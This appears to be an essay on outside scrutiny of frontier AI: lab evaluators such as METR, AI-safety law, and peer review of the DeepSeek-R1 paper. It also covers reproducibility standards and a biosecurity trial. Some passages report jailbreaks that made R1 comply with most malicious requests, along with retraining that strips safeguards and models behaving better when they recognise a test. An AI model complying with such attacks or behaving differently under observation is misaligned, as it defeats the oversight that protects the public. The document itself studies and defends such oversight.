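Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to detect risks before they affect the public. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some risks would go unexamined.

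Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, and John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week. The objection about numbers is also the easiest to address, because Anthropic could admit more evaluators and METR could concentrate on the few most important questions, as it did in the November report.

Giving METR a bank examiner's independence would be harder. A bank can't pick its examiners or end an examination because it dislikes the findings, and its regulator can order it to change its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern. METR's permission to publish without approval is valuable during an assessment, but Anthropic doesn't have to invite METR back. An evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to be tactful, and METR has acknowledged adjusting an earlier project to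 protect its relationships with AI companies.

However, METR has one advantage over American bank examiners, which is that it can publish findings. Bank examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential, partly because a bad report could cause customers to withdraw their money, and the public relies on the regulator to act on them. AI evaluators have no regulator with comparable powers, so publication is their main way of putting pressure on a company. A redaction therefore does more damage to an AI evaluation than secrecy does to a bank examination.

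### Rules on audits and safety reports

The contracts matter because the law requires little outside evaluation. The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, includes a promise of independent evaluations (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*), but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Such a promise leaves companies wide latitude over the terms of evaluation, which differ between Anthropic and OpenAI.

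California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to involve outside evaluators, and it leaves an evaluator's right to publish to its contract with the developer.

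The act treats redactions more strictly than several of the contracts do. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The developer writes the explanation itself, whereas under Anthropic's new terms METR can publicly disagree with it.

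As introduced in 2025, another Californian proposal, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This could discourage auditors from approving bad work to please a client, but enrolment alone would not give an honest auditor access to a company's records.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to outside evaluations, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. They send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

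The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Those experts would not rely on the developer to invite them back, so the main objection to the comparison with bank examiners would not apply to them. But the act requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The experts might therefore see more than METR saw at Anthropic and still be unable to publish what they learned.

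## Peer review of AI research: the DeepSeek-R1 paper and safety claims

Journal referees see far less of a company's evidence than the European Commission's experts could, but they can insist on changes to a paper that anyone can then read. AI companies rarely submit their main models for peer review. The best-known exception is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a preprint on how it trained the model. R1 solved problems in mathematics and programming about as well as the leading American models, and anyone could download it. American share prices fell sharply after the release. On 17 September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of an article by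 *Nature*'s own news staff.

In an editorial accompanying the paper, *Nature* invited other companies to submit their models. It argued that companies otherwise assess their own work, and that referees can demand evidence for a claim without learning trade secrets. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said that unless companies normally publish much of this process, it is very hard to evaluate whether their systems pose risks.

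### From preprint to paper

R1's basic training method is simple enough to describe briefly, which helped other laboratories to test it. DeepSeek took an existing language model, gave it problems with known answers and let it make 16 attempts at each. A program marked every attempt, and the training made the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give a formula for how strongly each attempt counts:

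advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer scores one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training uses these advantages, so nobody has to write a model solution. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only this method. The released R1 also learned from edited examples of reasoning and from ratings of how helpful and safe its answers were.

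In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety, and toned down descriptions that made the model sound human. In the revised text, the researchers warn that R1's first-person reasoning may make users trust it more than they should. They add that this style mostly reflects their own engineering.

DeepSeek also gives the cost of training R1 for the first time: $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Readers can partly check the hours, because DeepSeek reports using 512 chips for 198 hours and then for about another 80, or roughly 142,000 chip-hours, plus 5,000 to create training examples. The total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model.

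The most useful addition for judging whether R1's test scores are genuine concerns contamination, the problem that led Epoch to keep its mathematics questions secret. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution. This filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. Guo and colleagues admit that it can't catch paraphrased questions, so R1 may have been trained on versions of the tests published before 2024.

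The new safety material is fairly candid. The researchers write that attackers can trick R1 into producing content such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. Anyone who downloads the model can also retrain it, which may remove its protections. The researchers rate the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an OpenAI model from May 2024. They rate it as superior when DeepSeek's separate "risk control system" is added. But people who run R1 on their own computers don't have to use that system, so the moderate rating is the relevant one for them.

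Peer review improved the public account of R1's risks, but it came too late to affect the decision to release the model. By the time the paper came out, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times.

### What the referees had to take on trust

Press reports in January had suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but it did not publish the training data. The revised paper acknowledges that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose.

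Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested the method was good enough without copying. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but only an inspection of the training data could show whether it had. Only DeepSeek's computing records could confirm the cost.

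The safety ratings also came from DeepSeek's own tests. About two weeks after *Nature* published the paper, the American testing centre CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested. CAISI had a political interest in that result. It also used different tests and comparison models, so the two assessments don't strictly contradict each other. But few people would call R1's safety moderate from CAISI's figures alone.

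One critic of the paper, a researcher in AI governance, welcomed the review but was uneasy about the standards behind it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* recommends mandatory, structured documentation of training data, interdisciplinary ethics review, and independent auditing. A journal could require the documentation before publication, but it would struggle to provide the auditing, because auditors would have to go into the company and read its records, and referees are usually unpaid volunteers working from a manuscript.

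### How much an acceptance means

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has tested the consistency of its reviewing twice. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions, to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%). In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

Those rates look better than they are, because committees that reject most papers will agree on many rejections by chance. The 2014 committees accepted about 22.5% of the papers. If each had simply drawn lots at that rate, they would have disagreed on

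2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%

of them. So the reviewers did better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin. When one committee accepted a paper, the other turned it down more than half the time. The 2021 organisers similarly estimated that running the process again would change about half the list of accepted papers.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. They found no correlation among the accepted papers. Among the rejected papers, most of which had gone to other venues, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This weakness is less worrying for safety research, because readers need to know whether a finding is sound more than whether it is among the year's best.

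The experiments also affect how to interpret Google's objection to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. If two competent committees often disagree about the same work, a company can nearly always find a reviewer who sincerely thinks an inconvenient paper does not meet the standard for publication.

Reviewers' workload probably causes some of the inconsistency. NeurIPS had 21,575 valid submissions and 20,518 reviewers for its 2025 conference. If each paper needs four reviews, the average reviewer would write about four. A journal such as *Nature* handles far fewer papers and can ask for several rounds of revision, so NeurIPS's disagreement rates may not apply to R1's review.

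### Speed, and the papers nobody submits

Almost eight months passed between R1's preprint and its publication in *Nature*. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines benchmark results, models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 kept it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change four or five times before a paper like R1's went from preprint to publication. DeepSeek itself released an improved R1 in May 2025, before the *Nature* paper appeared.

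A delay of this length does little harm to a paper about a method. Sun said that almost all 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way, and most of the researchers doing it had worked from the January preprint. Claims about a particular model's safety lose value much faster, although R1's users could still benefit from a late safety section because downloaded copies remained in use.

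Preprints can also get a safety finding checked quickly. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues posted one showing that a model they had trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. By June researchers at OpenAI had reproduced the effect and proposed an explanation. *Nature* published the paper in January 2026, after specialists had been building on it for most of a year. Replication is a stricter test than peer review because other researchers have to get the same result. But it requires a published method and a model that outsiders can retrain, so most company tests of unreleased models can't be checked this way.

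Faster review wouldn't expose a study that nobody submits, such as Meta's Project Mercury. Referees could ask for more about safety in the DeepSeek-R1 paper only because DeepSeek submitted it for review.

### A reproducibility standard for safety claims

Four computer scientists at Oxford call on conferences to use what influence they have in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). They describe an "evidential inversion". A routine result in image recognition normally comes with its code and a fixed set of test data. A claim that outside testers found a model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons normally comes as a few paragraphs of prose, even though it may decide whether a company releases the model.

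Their standard would apply to a claim that a model is safe enough, rather than to a bare score. A paper could report that a model refused 94% of harmful requests without having to meet the standard, unless its conclusion used that figure to argue that the model is ready for release. A paper counts as frontier research if it concerns a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or if it reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous cyberattacks or strategic deception. Reporting such a test is enough, even if the test found nothing.

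R1 is a useful test of this definition. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The model underneath R1 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

about a third of the threshold. A rule based on computing power alone would have missed a model that moved stock markets. Vishwarupe and colleagues add a backstop for claims that justify the release of any widely deployed model, and it might well have covered DeepSeek's safety ratings.

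Authors would list each safety claim, say what evidence someone would need to check it, and choose one of three levels of disclosure. They would also have to state the exact model version they tested and which safeguards were running. Reviewers could challenge the chosen level.

| Level | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes for it, and the exact model version | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
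| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | The full material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a public summary that justifies the redactions | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why | Context only, and never a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

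They illustrate this with an invented paper that makes three claims. The first is that training raised the refusal rate on a public set of dangerous questions from 71% to 94%, which anyone could check. The second is based on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons, which a panel would have to see. The third is that incidents showed no worsening pattern over 90 days of use. Outsiders can't examine the evidence for this last claim, so the authors could mention it but not base their argument on it.

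The scheme would start with a checklist in its first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers. Its members would be staff of national AI safety institutes and academics without ties to the companies. They could not review work by anyone they had collaborated with in the previous five years. From the third year, papers would carry a label showing their level of disclosure. NeurIPS could reject a paper outright if its authors had claimed a need for confidentiality in bad faith.

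Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that some evaluations are too dangerous to publish by arguing that the controlled level doesn't require publication, and that ethics boards already review patients' data in confidence. This is convincing, and the vetted access to the AI-designed protein study works in much the same way. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept a second objection, that repeating an offline test reveals little about how a model behaves with real users, but argue that a precise statement of what researchers tested at least lets readers trace the uncertainty.

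Vishwarupe and colleagues have a weaker answer to the concern that companies might stop submitting papers and publish their claims elsewhere. They respond that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't satisfy even a confidential panel. But developers already make their most consequential safety claims in system cards, which governments and customers read without waiting for conference review. Developers would therefore lose much less by avoiding peer review than drug companies would have lost by refusing to register trials.

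The panel would also have trouble staying independent. The proposal names national institutes and evaluators such as METR as possible hosts for confidential reviews, and both rely on developers for access to unreleased models. In a small field, a strict rule on past collaboration could exclude many qualified reviewers. The checklist avoids these difficulties, and NeurIPS could adopt it without building anything new.

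### Norms for alignment research

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University thinks the problem starts with what AI researchers accept as evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie points out that most AI papers try to show that a system can do something, and judge it by its average performance. Alignment researchers, who try to keep the behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values, have to show that a system will not do something, even in rare cases and under attack.

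A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent tests without a single dangerous response. So even a perfect record on those tests only makes failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 unlikely, and a popular chatbot may answer many millions of requests a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for cases that testers missed, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

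Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for journals, funders and laboratories. It calls for stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse, and treats a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive serious attempts to refute it. Researchers would test systems adversarially and have independent teams verify their results. Navaie also counts preregistered hypotheses among the norms that make knowledge reliable. A four-level disclosure ladder is meant to reconcile openness with commercial confidentiality and information hazards, and a separate procedure would decide disputes about hazardous findings.

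To measure how far current practice falls short, Navaie registered a study of at least 30 alignment papers and has reported a pilot on ten of them. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim, and only one met the standard for transparency. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, for which he credits the field. Because the sample is so small, up to 28% of the literature could still have independent checking. Navaie also did all the coding himself, which is a weakness because the result supports his own proposal. The full study will use a second coder.

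In a separate check on eight papers, people applying the scoring system largely agreed with one another, with agreement of 0.79 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This means that the code is usable, but not that papers which follow it are more often right. The code also doesn't certify any system as safe, and Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests could do that for a general-purpose model. He compares his standards to those for clinical trials, which can't cover every kind of patient either but make claims about treatments easier to challenge.

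A practical objection is that a laboratory that adopts strict rules on its own will publish more slowly than its competitors and report more of its own failures. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that institutions have to solve together. But his code, like the Oxford group's standard, can't affect a study that a company keeps to itself.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Stricter publication standards can also reduce fears about AI. Language models do well on written biology tests, and many researchers have worried that they could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial that tested this. In summer 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

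The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Other results looked more alarming. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and in cell culture 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Preregistration mattered here because a paper built around that comparison would have misled readers, as some of the antidepressant articles did.

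The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would need about 320 people in each group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The participants were also novices, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI could help a trained biologist.

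The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones had replaced them by the time the results came out. Repeating it with current models would take several hundred volunteers and a summer of laboratory work, and those models would probably be out of date too before anyone had analysed the data.
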